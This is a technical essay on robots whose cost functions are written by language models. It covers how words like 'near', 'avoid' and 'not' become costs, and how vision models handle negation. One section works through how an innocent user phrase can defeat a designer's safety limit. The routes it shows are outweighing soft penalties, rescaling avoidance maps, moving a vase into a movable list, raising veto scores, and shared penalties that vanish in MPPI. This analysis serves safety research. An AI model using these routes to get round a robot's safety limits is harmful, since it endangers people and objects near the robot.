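*Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal logic in which "close to" means that the gap between two shapes is at most one constant, and "far from" means that it is at least another. Because the constants are separate, an object can be neither close nor far. Whoever writes the specification can set the constants, or the software can learn them from demonstrations.

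Each condition also has a score, which is positive when the condition holds. For "close to", the score is the limit minus the gap. A yes/no check accepts any position within the limit, but an optimiser that maximises the score would push the cup right up to the laptop. So the same definition gives the third meaning in the table when the software uses it as a test, and the first when it is used as a goal.

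A user can also set the distance without naming a number. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), a person teaches a robot a word like "near" by pointing out pairs of objects, and the software works out an acceptable range from the distances in those examples. The paper notes that the robot may learn something more specific than the teacher intended. This could happen if every example of "near" also had one object to the left of the other.

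### When "near" is a condition

In "move slowly near the laptop", the word "near" limits where a speed rule applies. It doesn't mean the robot should approach the laptop. VoxPoser can express this with its speed map. In simulation, Huang and colleagues told the robot to move somewhere, keeping to a given speed while it was within a given number of centimetres of a block. VoxPoser succeeded in 100% of episodes with familiar details and 95% with new ones, compared with 10% and 0% for the system with ready-made actions. However, the instruction included the distance, so these results don't show how well GPT-4 would choose one if the instruction said only "near".

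A model-predictive controller could instead add a penalty for moving fast within 15 cm of the laptop. The robot can avoid this penalty either by slowing down or by staying away. If delays are penalized heavily enough, the plan with the lowest total penalty may be a detour at full speed, which turns "move slowly near the laptop" into "avoid the laptop". VoxPoser doesn't have this problem because its planner leaves speed out of the cost function.

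### Four meanings of "avoid"

"Avoid the vase" is just as open to interpretation. The table compares three paths that pass the vase at different distances, using another invented radius, 10 cm.

| Meaning of "avoid" | 3 cm away | 12 cm away | 25 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bump that fades with distance | High cost | Lower cost | Little or no cost |
| A penalty inside a fixed radius | Full penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
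| A forbidden region | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ban on contact only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With a fading bump, the planner may keep moving outward as long as the extra distance adds less cost than the fading removes. Sharma and colleagues chose a cone-shaped bump for their training maps, and their network learned to reproduce it. In VoxPoser, GPT-4 sets the radius and value, but the team set fixed values for the blur that makes the edge fade and the weight of the whole avoidance map.

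The user can set a fixed radius, as in "stay at least 7 cm from the block". The penalty then starts at 7 cm, but somebody else still has to choose its size, which determines how much the planner must gain before it will break the 7 cm rule.

A forbidden region has a radius and a shape but no penalty weight, because the planner must not enter it even if doing so would lower the cost of the rest of the path. In a ROS cost map, the software's designers set the cost value that counts as lethal, and whoever fills in the map chooses which cells reach it.

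A ban on contact sets no minimum distance between the robot and an object. In LAPP, the user lists the objects the arm may touch, while *IMPACT* uses scores from GPT-4o to select them. Either way, the ban permits a path that misses an object by a millimetre, which is acceptable for a sofa but not for a hot stove.

A fixed library can also rule out some of these meanings. None of the 12 terms in *Objectives as Policies* penalises a point for being too close to an object regardless of direction. The nearest equivalent keeps a minimum gap along one axis, such as 10 cm to the left of the vase. Another term penalises the robot for touching a target, but not for contact through a tool. If the robot were carrying a tray that the program listed as the tool, the tray could hit the vase without adding to that term. The team's own penalty for disturbing objects would apply only if the vase moved.

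### A new objective without retraining

None of these changes requires training, because the optimiser takes the cost function as an input. If a language model replaces one term between two cycles, the next plan minimises the new sum with the same sampling method and simulator. Lu and colleagues used the same controller settings for all their tasks and never updated the language model's weights, so only the programs determined whether the robot tilted a cup or pushed a box.

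This flexibility is the main attraction of such systems. Users can state preferences that no designer foresaw, even while the robot is working. In a demonstration by Huang and colleagues, a user watching VoxPoser put a lid on a teapot typed "you're off by 1cm", and the robot adjusted its movement. A developer might have to collect new examples to get the same correction from a policy trained from demonstrations.

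Explicit terms are also easier to inspect. If the cup keeps ending up against the laptop, an engineer can find the plain distance in the program and replace it with a ring. A network that turns images directly into movements has no equivalent line to edit. This only helps if somebody reads the program before the robot acts or notices the mistake afterwards.

Testing the planner under one instruction doesn't show how it will behave under another. Some results still apply, such as how fast the optimiser runs and how accurately the simulator predicts a push. But a new phrase changes which plan has the lowest cost, and it can create local minima that were absent from earlier tests. In *RECAST*, one clause about grass determined whether the robot left the pavement or stopped.

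In VoxPoser's simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 90% of episodes when told to move to the left, front or top of a block whose colour could appear in the prompts' worked examples. Success fell to 55% when it was told to move to the right or back of a block in a new colour. The planner and its weights were the same, and moving right is not obviously harder for an arm than moving left. The colours changed along with the directions, so the drop can't be attributed to the direction words alone.

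Testing every instruction in advance is rarely possible. Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser with 13 templates that can generate 2,766 instructions. They ran 20 episodes per template with familiar details and 20 with new ones, so VoxPoser attempted at most 520 of those instructions. People at home will also give instructions that don't fit any of the templates.

### The eraser that stayed in the gripper

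Lu and colleagues describe a case in which one leftover term changed the outcome of a task. The robot was instructed to place a blackboard eraser on a box and release it. One of the library's terms, "object held", has an error of 0 when both fingers are touching the object and 1 otherwise. While the robot carries the eraser, this term helps by discouraging motions that would drop it.

After a failed attempt in simulation, the language model revised its program but kept "object held" as a running cost in the last stage, where the robot was supposed to let go of the eraser. Every step after the fingers opened would have added to the cost, while holding on added nothing, so the robot didn't let go. The controller correctly minimised the objective in the program.

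In the second round of feedback, the language model received the record of the new failure, removed the term and added another stage for the eraser to settle. On the next attempt, the robot placed the eraser and released it.

This mistake had little consequence because it happened in simulation. It was also easy to detect because Lu and colleagues had written fixed success criteria for each task, separate from the completion thresholds in the generated program. Nobody will have written such criteria for an instruction that somebody has just typed at home. If the software relied on the program's own thresholds, a flawed program could meet all of them with the eraser still in the gripper, and the language model would get no failure signal to learn from.

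### How well do models judge distance and style?

A language model that writes costs should at least be able to recognise a path that stays away from a lamp. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, tested this with 558 problems set in simulated homes. For each problem, they generated 50 paths from start to goal, grouped similar ones and kept one from each group. They then wrote a description that fitted only one of the remaining paths.

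In the most successful version of the test, the VLM was given one picture with all the paths shown as coloured dots. It rated each path out of 100 for how well it matched the instruction, and the highest-rated path counted as its answer. Accuracy fell when the VLM rated each path in a separate picture. The team suspects that the VLM's ratings were inconsistent between pictures. If so, cost maps could have the same problem, because a planner often adds up scores from separate model queries.

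Qwen2.5-VL did best on the navigation problems, choosing correctly in 71.4% of them. It got 67 of 90 right when the instruction was about distance from objects, and 23 of 36 when it was about the style of the path, such as straight or zigzag. On problems with a robot arm, it was right 65.5% of the time overall. These results are modest, because some problems offered only two paths, and guessing would be right half the time on those.

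A common failure was not recognising which path was shortest or longest. Ordinary software can measure path lengths exactly, which is a good reason to let a language model choose the term "path length" and leave the measuring to code. The models also sometimes picked a colour that wasn't in the picture.

After training on 98 examples, the smaller models improved by 10 to 57 percentage points, and one reached 75%, although the test set had only 28 problems.

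The study is only indirect evidence about cost maps, because the models chose among finished paths and didn't write costs. A model that can spot the path furthest from a lamp may still choose a poor radius for "away". The models were also old by 2026 (GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024), and newer ones may do considerably better.

### What happens to the word "not"?

Many vision systems find objects by similarity. CLIP, which Sharma and colleagues built on, converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) that such models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same numbers.

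In one test, the model had to choose the correct description of a photograph from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was in the picture, and 3% of the time when the correct description stated what was missing. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. CLIP often chose a sentence such as "this image does not include a person" for a photograph of a person, apparently because the word "person" matched the photograph and "not" had little effect.

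Larger models of the same type did no better. Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, since captions rarely mention what a photograph doesn't show. Training CLIP on millions of captions with negations raised its accuracy on another set of photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%.

The problem is less severe in models that process the text with a full language model. LLaVA, which combines a language model with CLIP's image encoder, did much better on the same questions. But *NegVQA* (2025), a test of 20 VLMs, still found significant weaknesses, and performance fell and then rose as models got larger. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show how well the models of late 2026 handle negation.

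Whether this weakness affects a robot depends on which part of the system receives the word "not". Suppose a system searches the camera image for whatever best matches "not the vase" and treats the matching pixels as a good place to go. The vase itself may match best, and the robot would move towards it. (This is an illustration, not a reported failure.)

VoxPoser avoids this by identifying the object separately from deciding whether the robot should approach or avoid it. GPT-4 passes only the word "vase" to the detector, then writes code that puts the result in the avoidance map, so the image model never has to process "not". BehAV's split between actions and objects has the same effect. The language model can still make a mistake. If it put the vase in the affordance map, the gripper would go to the vase even though the detector and planner worked correctly.

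End-to-end policies, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, have no separate step where code can set the sign. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and similar models on instructions like "Give me a tool, except the knife". In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 2.60% of cases. This suggests that the model mostly went for the excluded object, because picking at random should have worked more often.

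After the team added and trained some small layers, success rose to 88.45%. On real robots, it rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. The training paired each negated instruction with ordinary instructions that satisfied it, such as "pick up the hamburger" for "any food except the chips". The team chose the negated instructions in advance, so the results don't establish that the robot would understand an unfamiliar one. With a cost map, a developer could exclude the knife by writing code that finds all the tools and removes the knife from the list, as long as the detector labels it correctly.

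Even when code handles "not", changing the sign of the cost isn't enough. Suppose the instruction is "don't put the cup near the laptop", and the program changes the first cost in the table from d to −d. This cost keeps falling as the cup moves away, so the best position is as far as the arm can reach, possibly past the edge of the tabletop. Changing the sign of the ring cost is worse, because it can favor moving the cup toward the laptop. If the cup starts 5 cm away, moving it into contact lowers the cost, while moving it outward raises the cost until the gap reaches 15 cm.

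The logic that Luo and colleagues use also negates a condition by flipping the sign of its score. That works when the software only checks whether the score is above zero, but maximising the flipped score would again drive the cup as far away as possible. The cost max(0, 0.15 − d) fits the request better because it is zero beyond 15 cm, so only the other cost terms affect where the cup goes on the rest of the table.

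## How can one phrase defeat a safety limit?

A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a soft cost but not a hard constraint. However, a person or program has to define the constraint. If a language model generates the list of forbidden objects, one phrase can remove an object from the list. And if no plan satisfies the constraint, the software may relax it.

An ordinary request can defeat a limit that a designer added to prevent harm, such as a minimum distance from a person, even if the user isn't trying to trick the robot. The phrase can increase the benefit of breaking the limit, shrink the penalty relative to the other costs, or remove an object from the group that the limit protects. It can also leave the robot with only motions that break the limit equally, in which case some controllers behave as if the limit didn't exist.

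The calculations below show what the formulas permit. They use invented numbers, except where they rely on a published formula or setting. None of the papers on these systems reports changing one phrase and testing whether a safety limit still held, although a demonstration in *RECAST* comes close.

### Outweighing the penalty

Suppose a user asks a robot to put a cup near a laptop. Let x be the gripper's position in metres along a straight line, with the laptop at x = 1. The designer wants the gripper to stay on the near side of x = 0.5, because people's hands may be beyond that point, and has added a penalty of 10 for every metre past it:

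cost = w(x − 1)² + 10 × max(0, x − 0.5)

The language model sets w, the weight on getting close to the laptop. At w = 5, the robot stops at exactly 0.5, because one more centimetre would reduce the first term by about 0.05 and add 0.1 in penalty. If the user says "as near as possible" and the language model raises w to 20, the same centimetre reduces the first term by about 0.2. The robot then continues to 0.75, where another centimetre would add more penalty than it takes off the first term.

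| Weight w | Where the robot stops | Distance past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 20 | 0.75 m | 25 cm |
| 50 | 0.90 m | 40 cm |

An engineer who inspected the safety term afterwards would find the penalty unchanged at 10, and the controller would have minimised its objective correctly.

Even if w stays at 5, moving the laptop to x = 2 makes the robot stop at x = 1, half a metre past the limit, because the squared term pulls harder when the laptop is further away. Mild requests can also add up. If the laptop and the power socket are in the same place, either "near the laptop" or "near the power socket" alone at w = 6 leaves the robot at the limit. Together they act like a single weight of 12, and the robot stops 8 cm past the limit.

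### How strong is strong enough?

Control engineers call a penalty exact if it gives the same plan as a hard constraint whenever some plan can satisfy that constraint. A penalty proportional to the violation is exact when it grows at least as fast as the other costs would fall if the limit moved outwards. That rate of decrease is called the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the first term falls by w per metre at x = 0.5, so a penalty of 10 per metre is exact for any w up to 10.

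Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) applied such penalties to MPC in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, long before anyone connected a controller to a language model. Wills and Heath (2003), in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, warn that a penalty may stop being exact if the term proportional to the violation is too small. They also show by example that making this term very large can do harm, so a designer can't simply choose a huge value.

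A designer has to know the other costs to check the condition. That is reasonable in a factory, where the same engineers write the whole objective. But when a language model writes the other costs after the designer has chosen the penalty, a penalty that was exact in every test can stop being exact because a user says "as near as possible".

Squared penalties are never exact if anything pulls the robot past the limit, because they rise too slowly at first. If the designer in the example had used 10 × (x − 0.5)² past the limit, the robot would stop at about 0.67 even at w = 5. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would still leave an overshoot of 2.5 mm.

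This matters for *Objectives as Policies* (Lu and colleagues), which converts every error into a cost that is almost flat near zero. Suppose a program uses the library's "directional gap" term to keep the gripper 10 cm to the left of a vase, as a running cost with a scale of 20 mm and a weight of 1. If the other terms pull the gripper towards the vase with a strength of 0.03 per millimetre, it will settle 15 mm too close.

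The running cost also has a maximum slope, here 0.05 per millimetre. If the pull is stronger than that, this term can't stop the gripper at any distance, and the gripper will keep moving until the pull weakens or another term stops it. The limited slope is useful for goals but a drawback for a safety distance, because the penalty's growth lags furthest behind that of a squared cost when the violation is large.

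CoRAL's language model gave one term 1,000 times the weight of another. If the lower-weighted term had been a safety penalty, it would have had almost no effect.

Ordinary collision avoidance can also be a weighted term. The MPPI controller in Nav2 has a default weight of 20 for near-collisions and 1.5 for a general preference for low-cost areas. Separate weights let users tune the general preference without affecting the treatment of near-collisions. But the near-collision penalty is still added to the other terms, so a large enough term from a language model could outweigh it.

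### Why designers relax hard limits

A hard constraint would have stopped the robot at x = 0.5 whatever the value of w. Designers often avoid hard constraints because they can leave the controller with no solution. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 50 cm from people, and someone steps forward until they are 40 cm away. Every possible plan now starts by breaking the rule, so the solver finds no solution and the robot has no plan, even though backing away would help.

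*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) describes how an unexpected disturbance can make the constraints impossible to satisfy while the controller is running. The controller then needs a separate way to continue. Designers commonly replace the constraint with a penalty, as *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control With Robust Stability Guarantees* confirms.

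The usual method adds a slack variable, which measures how far a plan breaks the limit. The constraint "distance of at least 50 cm" becomes "distance plus slack of at least 50 cm", and the controller's objective penalizes slack. When the person is 40 cm away, the controller can use 10 cm of slack and look for a plan that needs less in the next moments. If the penalty is exact, the controller uses slack only when no plan can meet the original limit.

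Another reason to soften limits is that hard constraints can lead to stability problems, meaning that the system may fail to settle. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* describes this problem and notes that engineers usually find the right amount of softening by trial and error. This is much harder when users keep adding new costs at home.

When a robot can't satisfy every softened limit, the penalty weights determine which one it breaks. Suppose a robot has to pass through an 80 cm gap between a vase and a person, and should stay 50 cm from each. If we treat the robot as a point, the gap is 20 cm too narrow to meet both limits. If the penalty is 10 per metre for breaking the person's limit and 4 per metre for breaking the vase's, the robot passes 50 cm from the person and 30 cm from the vase.

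Now the user says "be especially careful with the vase", and the language model raises the vase's penalty to 12. The robot passes 50 cm from the vase and 30 cm from the person. The phrase didn't mention the person, whose penalty is still 10. Because both penalties grow in proportion to the violation, the robot moves all the way from one side to the other as soon as the vase's penalty exceeds the person's, rather than shifting gradually.

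*Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) makes the same general point about controllers without a language model. The penalty weights determine which limits the controller relaxes, and they get harder to choose as the number of slack variables grows. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) adds that weights chosen by trial and error don't adapt well when conditions change during operation. A new instruction is one such change, and it may add a limit with its own weight.

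### When a second warning weakens the first

Huang and colleagues normalised both of VoxPoser's maps and fixed their weights at 2 for attraction and 1 for avoidance, so GPT-4 can't make the goal more attractive by giving it a larger number. But normalisation can let one phrase change the strength of another.

For this illustration, write the attraction as a distance from the goal, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each cell then costs:

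2 × distance + avoidance

This example compares two paths that last the same number of steps. If the gripper arrives early, it waits at the goal, where the distance is zero. The distances along the direct path add up to 4.5, and the path crosses three cells near a vase, each with an avoidance value of 0.8. The distances along the detour add up to 7.5, and it stays out of the avoidance zone.

direct path: 2 × 4.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 11.4

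detour: 2 × 7.5 = 15

The direct path costs less, so a planner that compares whole paths sends the gripper through the zone. The weight on the avoidance map would have to be above 2.5 to prevent this. If a developer raises the weight from 1 to 3, the direct path costs 9 + 3 × 2.4 = 16.2, and the planner chooses the detour.

Then a user adds "and whatever you do, keep away from the stove". GPT-4 writes a value of 5 around the stove and leaves the vase at 1. If the software divides the avoidance map by its highest value, the stove's zone becomes 1 and every other value falls to a fifth, so the cells near the vase go from 0.8 to 0.16. The direct path now has a cost of 9 + 3 × 0.48 = 10.44, and the gripper goes past the vase again. The developer would need a weight above 12.5 to prevent this.

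The user only asked the robot to be more careful, and the stove may be at the other end of the table, far from both paths.

These sums only approximate VoxPoser's greedy search, which compares neighbouring cells instead of whole paths, but rescaling can affect that search too. Suppose each step towards the goal reduces the distance by 0.1, which lowers the cost by 0.2. With the published weight of 1, stepping into a cell with an avoidance value of 0.8 raises the cost by 0.6 overall, so the search takes a sideways step that leaves the cost unchanged instead. After the phrase about the stove, the same step lowers the cost by 0.04, so the gripper enters the zone. VoxPoser's finer grid and its blurring would change these numbers, because they would spread the gain and the penalty over smaller steps.

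Whether this happens in VoxPoser depends on how the software normalises the maps. The paper mentions normalisation but doesn't explain the method. The scored avoidance tasks wouldn't have revealed the problem, because each instruction names only one object to avoid.

A high temperature in MPPI also weakens every penalty. Lu and colleagues adjust the temperature between cycles, based on the rollouts' weights. Such methods commonly raise it when a few rollouts dominate the average. If theirs does, a heavily weighted new term that spreads the costs further apart could raise the temperature and weaken every other penalty. The effect would be limited if the new term also favoured the safe rollouts.

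### Moving an object out of the protected group

Some limits apply only to certain categories of object, and a language model decides which objects belong to them. In LAPP the user lists the objects that the arm may touch, and in *IMPACT* a score of 5 instead of 6 lifts a ban on contact. A phrase that changes an object's category can therefore remove its protection without having to outweigh a penalty.

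*Objectives as Policies* has a category of this kind. Its penalty for disturbing objects leaves out the objects to be moved, which the VLM lists for each stage in a field called "movable_objects". Without this exemption, a robot told to push a box would be penalised for moving it.

Suppose the robot has to push the box to the other side of a table and a vase is in the way. Pushing the box straight across would slide the vase 5 cm, and going around it would add 2 to the cost. If the penalty for disturbing the vase is 1 per centimetre, the direct route adds 5, so the robot goes around. Then the user says "clear a space for the box", and the VLM adds the vase to the list because the vase is in that space. The direct route now adds nothing, so the robot pushes the vase.

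The VLM could have a good reason to list the vase, since clearing a space means moving things and the user may have expected the robot to put the vase somewhere safe. But once the vase is on the list, this penalty is the same whether the robot lifts it carefully or shoves it aside.

Some other penalties would still apply. The controller penalises large contact forces in every stage, which would discourage a hard blow but might allow a gentle push towards the edge of the table. The VLM could also add a term to keep the vase upright, if it recognised the danger.

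The system reviews each program and tries it in simulation, but either step may miss an overlong list. In the review, the VLM checks whether each stage can follow the previous one, whether objectives conflict, and whether the robot can achieve the required grasps and contacts. It does not check whether each object belongs on the list.

The mistake could also pass the fixed success criteria for the simulated attempts. For the direct push, the box has to move at least 60 mm in the right direction through contact with the robot. A program that did this but also knocked over a vase could count as a success, and the VLM would receive no failure record. The four test tasks involve an eraser, a cup and a box, so the experiments don't show how often a VLM would list an object that it should protect.

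By contrast, the gripper's closing force is limited to 25 newtons in every experiment, and the generated program has no field for changing that limit. If a user says "hold it as tightly as you can", the VLM can generate a command to close the gripper, but the limit stays the same.

### A veto that depends on the same scores

The veto in *RECAST* relies on scores that the VLM gives surfaces and objects after reading the user's instruction. The veto looks safer than a penalty because an attractive destination can't outweigh it, but the instruction could still influence those scores.

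Suppose a traffic cone stands on ground with a terrain score of 0.9, and ignore the blurring and the way the software combines values along a path. If the VLM gives the cone a score of 0.1, the collision map has a hole 0.9 deep around it. The value at the centre of that hole is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09

This is below the threshold of 0.35 used in simulation, so the veto rejects the path. The user then says "you can brush past the cones", and the VLM raises the cone's score to 0.5. The value becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is above the threshold, so the path passes.

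This calculation applies where the vision model labels the pixels as ground. If it labels them as the cone instead, the terrain score is the cone's score, and the value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That still fails in simulation but passes on the real robot (threshold 0.15). The table gives the lowest score at which the robot would pass the veto.

| Label on the pixels | Simulation (threshold 0.35) | Real robot (threshold 0.15) |
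|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| The obstacle itself | 0.59 | 0.39 |

On the real robot, a fairly small change in how the VLM rates an object can therefore be enough to defeat the safety limit. The blurring would change these figures, and a path that also crossed worse ground could still violate the limit.

The VLM could also leave "cone" off the list of labels it gives the vision model, for example after the instruction "ignore the cones". The vision model gives each pixel the most likely label on that list, so the cone's pixels would get another label, perhaps "pavement" with a score of 0.9. The software also wouldn't make a hole for the cone. The path would then easily pass the veto at either threshold.

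The paper argues that an out-of-date answer from the VLM can't let an unsafe path through, because only the map built from the newest picture can veto a path. This is true of an object's position but not its score, which the software reuses. If the VLM interpreted "you can brush past the cones" too broadly, the veto would be too lenient until the VLM changed its scores.

One of the paper's experiments gives indirect evidence of how much the obstacle scores matter. When the team scored candidate paths with the terrain map alone, 24 simulated episodes (28.2%) had a collision, compared with 19 (22.4%) for the full system. The difference could be chance. The change also removed the heading and gap maps, and the terrain map still gave obstacles low scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the holes around obstacles.

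### When every option breaks the limit

Because MPPI subtracts the lowest cost in the batch, a penalty that all the rollouts share disappears.

Suppose a controller adds a flat penalty of 1,000 to any rollout in which the gripper touches a vase. Three rollouts have costs of 4, 5 and 7 before the penalty. If only the first touches the vase, its cost becomes 1,004, and its share of the plan falls to practically nothing. If all three touch the vase, the costs are 1,004, 1,005 and 1,007. After the subtraction they are 0, 1 and 3, the same as they would have been without any penalty:

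| Cost before the penalty | Cost with the penalty | Share of the plan (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,004 | 71% |
| 5 | 1,005 | 26% |
| 7 | 1,007 | 4% |

Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference. MPPI also has no built-in signal that every rollout is bad. It averages them and returns a plan, whereas *RECAST*'s veto would stop the robot if it rejected every candidate.

The library in *Objectives as Policies* includes a term that could behave like this. When the robot has to push something with a tool, the term gives an error of 1 if the robot itself touches the target at any point in the predicted motion, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the gripper slips and is touching the target when the controller starts to plan. Every rollout includes that contact and gets an error of 1, so the term wouldn't make the controller move the gripper away.

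A penalty that grows with the length of the contact works better. Suppose the lowest-cost of the three rollouts keeps pushing the vase for all 600 simulation steps, the second pushes it for 100 steps, and the third backs away after 10. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, their costs become 64, 15 and 8. The third rollout now makes up 99.9% of the plan instead of 4%. All three still break the rule, but the controller can distinguish a brief contact from a long one.

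A user can cause this problem by forbidding too much. Suppose the gripper is above the middle of a table and the user says "the whole table is off limits". If the gripper can't move clear of the table within the 1.2 seconds that the controller simulates, every rollout stays in forbidden space and gets the same total penalty, so the new rule has no effect on the choice between them.

It could even remove an older rule. Some systems, such as BehAV, keep only the highest cost when several apply to a cell. If the whole table has the maximum cost in such a system, a path over the vase costs the same as a path over bare wood. If the map added the costs together instead, the vase's avoidance zone would still have a higher cost than the rest of the table.

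### Has anyone measured this?

The closest test is the night-time demonstration in *RECAST*, where one sentence about the grass determined whether the robot crossed it or stopped. A phrase can therefore decide what a veto allows. But the system was meant to respond to the sentence, and the grass was not dangerous, so the demonstration doesn't show that an innocent phrase would make the VLM raise the score of a real hazard.

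The other evidence is more indirect. VoxPoser succeeded less often at pushing a block when the instruction added an obstacle to avoid, but the reported figures don't show whether the block hit the obstacle. The leftover "object held" term in *Objectives as Policies* changed what the robot did but didn't affect a safety limit.

The failures calculated in this section occur only if the language model outputs an unfortunate number while the protected object is in the way. Both are probably uncommon in any one request, so the calculations may seem contrived, but a household robot receives many requests. If one in 2,000 led to a broken limit, a robot that carried out 20 requests a day would break one about every 100 days.

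Experiments of the usual size can't detect a rate that low. If a robot obeyed a limit in all 40 test episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 episodes without a failure.

A small, direct test could start by looking for the phrases that cause the problem. Researchers would run the same simulated scene with and without an added phrase, such as "as near as possible" or a warning about a second object. They would record the robot's closest distance to the protected object and whether it finished its task. They would also need to ask the language model for new costs several times per phrase, because it may choose different weights each time. The controllers in these systems already calculate most of the necessary distances and contacts for planning.

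## What happens when the map is wrong or out of date?

A robot arm told to "avoid the glass" can still knock it over, even if the language model picks a sensible radius and the penalty outweighs every other term in the planner's cost function. The penalty applies around the vision software's estimate of the glass's position, which may be wrong.

| What went wrong | What the map contains | What the planner does |
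|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't detect the glass | No avoidance zone | Treats the space as free |
| It labels a plastic tumbler "glass" and overlooks the real one | A zone around the tumbler | Goes around the tumbler, possibly into the glass |
| It places the glass 15 cm too far to the right | A zone over bare table | Goes around an empty spot |
| Someone moves the glass after the software has looked | A zone where the glass used to be | Goes around an empty spot |

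In each case the planner correctly finds a low-cost path on the map it has. Unless a separate geometric check detects the obstacle, nothing signals a problem before the collision.

### A missed object looks like empty space

If VoxPoser's detector misses the glass, the cells around it stay at 0 in the avoidance map, the same value as bare table.

When the detector misses an object, whether the program stops can depend on how GPT-4 wrote it. If `detect("glass")` returns an empty list, code that asks for the first entry stops with a Python error, and the arm doesn't move. Code that loops over the list runs without an error, and the arm moves with an empty avoidance map. The loop is better when there are two glasses on the table, because it can add both to the map.

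The *RECAST* paper names missed objects as the system's main limitation, because whatever its vision models miss never enters the map. The system has two chances to detect an obstacle. If the object detector misses a traffic cone and leaves no hole for it in the collision map, the cone's pixels can still get a low terrain score. If the model that labels the pixels also misses the cone, both the map and the veto treat it as pavement.

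CATNAV, by Potnis and colleagues, assigns zero cost to pixels it can't identify. For each pixel, it multiplies each label's probability by its risk and picks the label with the highest result. If that label's probability doesn't pass a threshold, the pixel's cost is zero. Oddly, this means a pixel can get zero cost even when the label picked for it is high-risk.

Suppose a pixel is 60% likely to be pavement, with a risk of 0.1, and 30% likely to be broken glass, with a risk of 0.9. The software picks broken glass because its probability times its risk is higher (0.27, against 0.06 for pavement). With a probability threshold of 0.4 (an invented value), 30% is too low, so the pixel gets a cost of zero. If broken glass had not been on the list, the pixel would have counted as pavement and had a cost of 0.1, so a 30% chance of broken glass has made the ground look safer than plain pavement. Using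 the product itself as the cost, much as BehAV does, would avoid this.

### Wrong labels and wrong positions

A wrong label often causes two errors at once. In the tumbler example, the robot protects the tumbler unnecessarily and fails to protect the glass. Text visible in a scene can also cause a VLM to misidentify objects. If the map falsely labels an object as a glass and no real glass is nearby, the robot usually just takes a detour. But under a hard constraint, an imaginary glass in a narrow passage can leave the robot with no path.

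Drinking glasses are also hard to locate. VoxPoser relies on depth cameras, which often measure the surface behind a transparent object instead of the object itself. So even if the detector outlines the glass perfectly in the image, the avoidance zone might end up well behind it.

Small position errors reduce the margin on one side of an object. For example, if a glass has a radius of 4 cm and its avoidance zone has a radius of 10 cm, a correctly placed zone extends 6 cm beyond the glass all round, ignoring VoxPoser's blurring. Shifting the zone 5 cm to the right reduces the margin on the left to 1 cm, and shifting it 15 cm leaves the glass completely outside the zone.

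A misplaced avoidance zone can be worse than no zone. Without one, a gripper whose direct path passes 15 cm to the right of a glass would move past it safely. If the zone meant for the glass lies on that path instead, the planner has to go around the zone, and going left steers the gripper into the glass.

### Where VoxPoser's errors came from

Huang and colleagues sorted errors into three kinds in simulation, where the true positions and physics are known. A perception error, such as a missed glass, comes from the vision models. A dynamics error is a wrong prediction of how things will move. A specification error is a wrong cost or setting, for example when the language model writes an incorrect value map.

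VoxPoser had a lower specification error than the other two methods, a U-Net and one that used ready-made actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the U-Net, which has no separate perception module, so its specification errors include its vision mistakes. The method with ready-made actions had no dynamics model, so it could not make dynamics errors.

On the real robot, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to objects' starting positions and less reliable at finding parts of objects than whole ones, which is a problem for an instruction like "open the top drawer", where the robot has to find a handle. The robot failed in 21 of its 100 scored trials, so if "most" refers to those trials, it could mean as few as 11 failures. Still, this suggests that a better language model alone would have fixed only a minority of the errors.

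### How reliable are newer detectors?

The detector in VoxPoser dates from 2022. SAM3, the model in the Nav2 tutorial, has a component that first estimates whether the requested object is in the picture. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tests how well this works when a robot has to find an object in pictures it took earlier, or report that the object is absent.

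They used eight scanned apartments with 100 queries each, about 30% of them for objects that weren't there. When SAM3 searched every picture, it found 72.5% of the objects that were present and correctly reported 67.6% of the absent ones as absent. On a real robot's pictures of a campus building, the figures were 85.7% and 68.8%, but from only 36 queries. (With 15 queries for absent objects, 68.8% isn't a whole number of queries, so the calculation must have included something else.)

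These error rates are for whole searches, not single pictures. Each search covered hundreds of pictures, so SAM3 had many chances to detect something that was there or falsely detect something that wasn't.

A faster method used written captions to select five pictures and ran SAM3 only on those. In the apartments, it recognised 92.5% of absent objects as absent but found only 63.8% of those present. Paul and colleagues value recognising absent objects because a false match sends the robot on a wasted trip. For "avoid the glass", a miss is worse than a false match, because the robot can break the glass instead of just taking a detour. A developer who reuses a detector tuned for fetching to avoid objects should probably let it report less certain matches.

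The wording of a query can also affect whether an object is found. SAM3's exhaustive search found 92% of objects described by a short noun phrase, but far fewer when the query included a colour or a location, as in "backpack by the couch". If a user says "avoid the tall glass by the sink" and the software passes on the whole phrase, the added detail may make the glass harder to find.

Results were much worse without the visual check. A language model choosing from the captions alone correctly rejected at most 9% of absent objects. It was allowed to guess that an object was present even if no caption mentioned it, such as dish soap in a picture of a kitchen sink.

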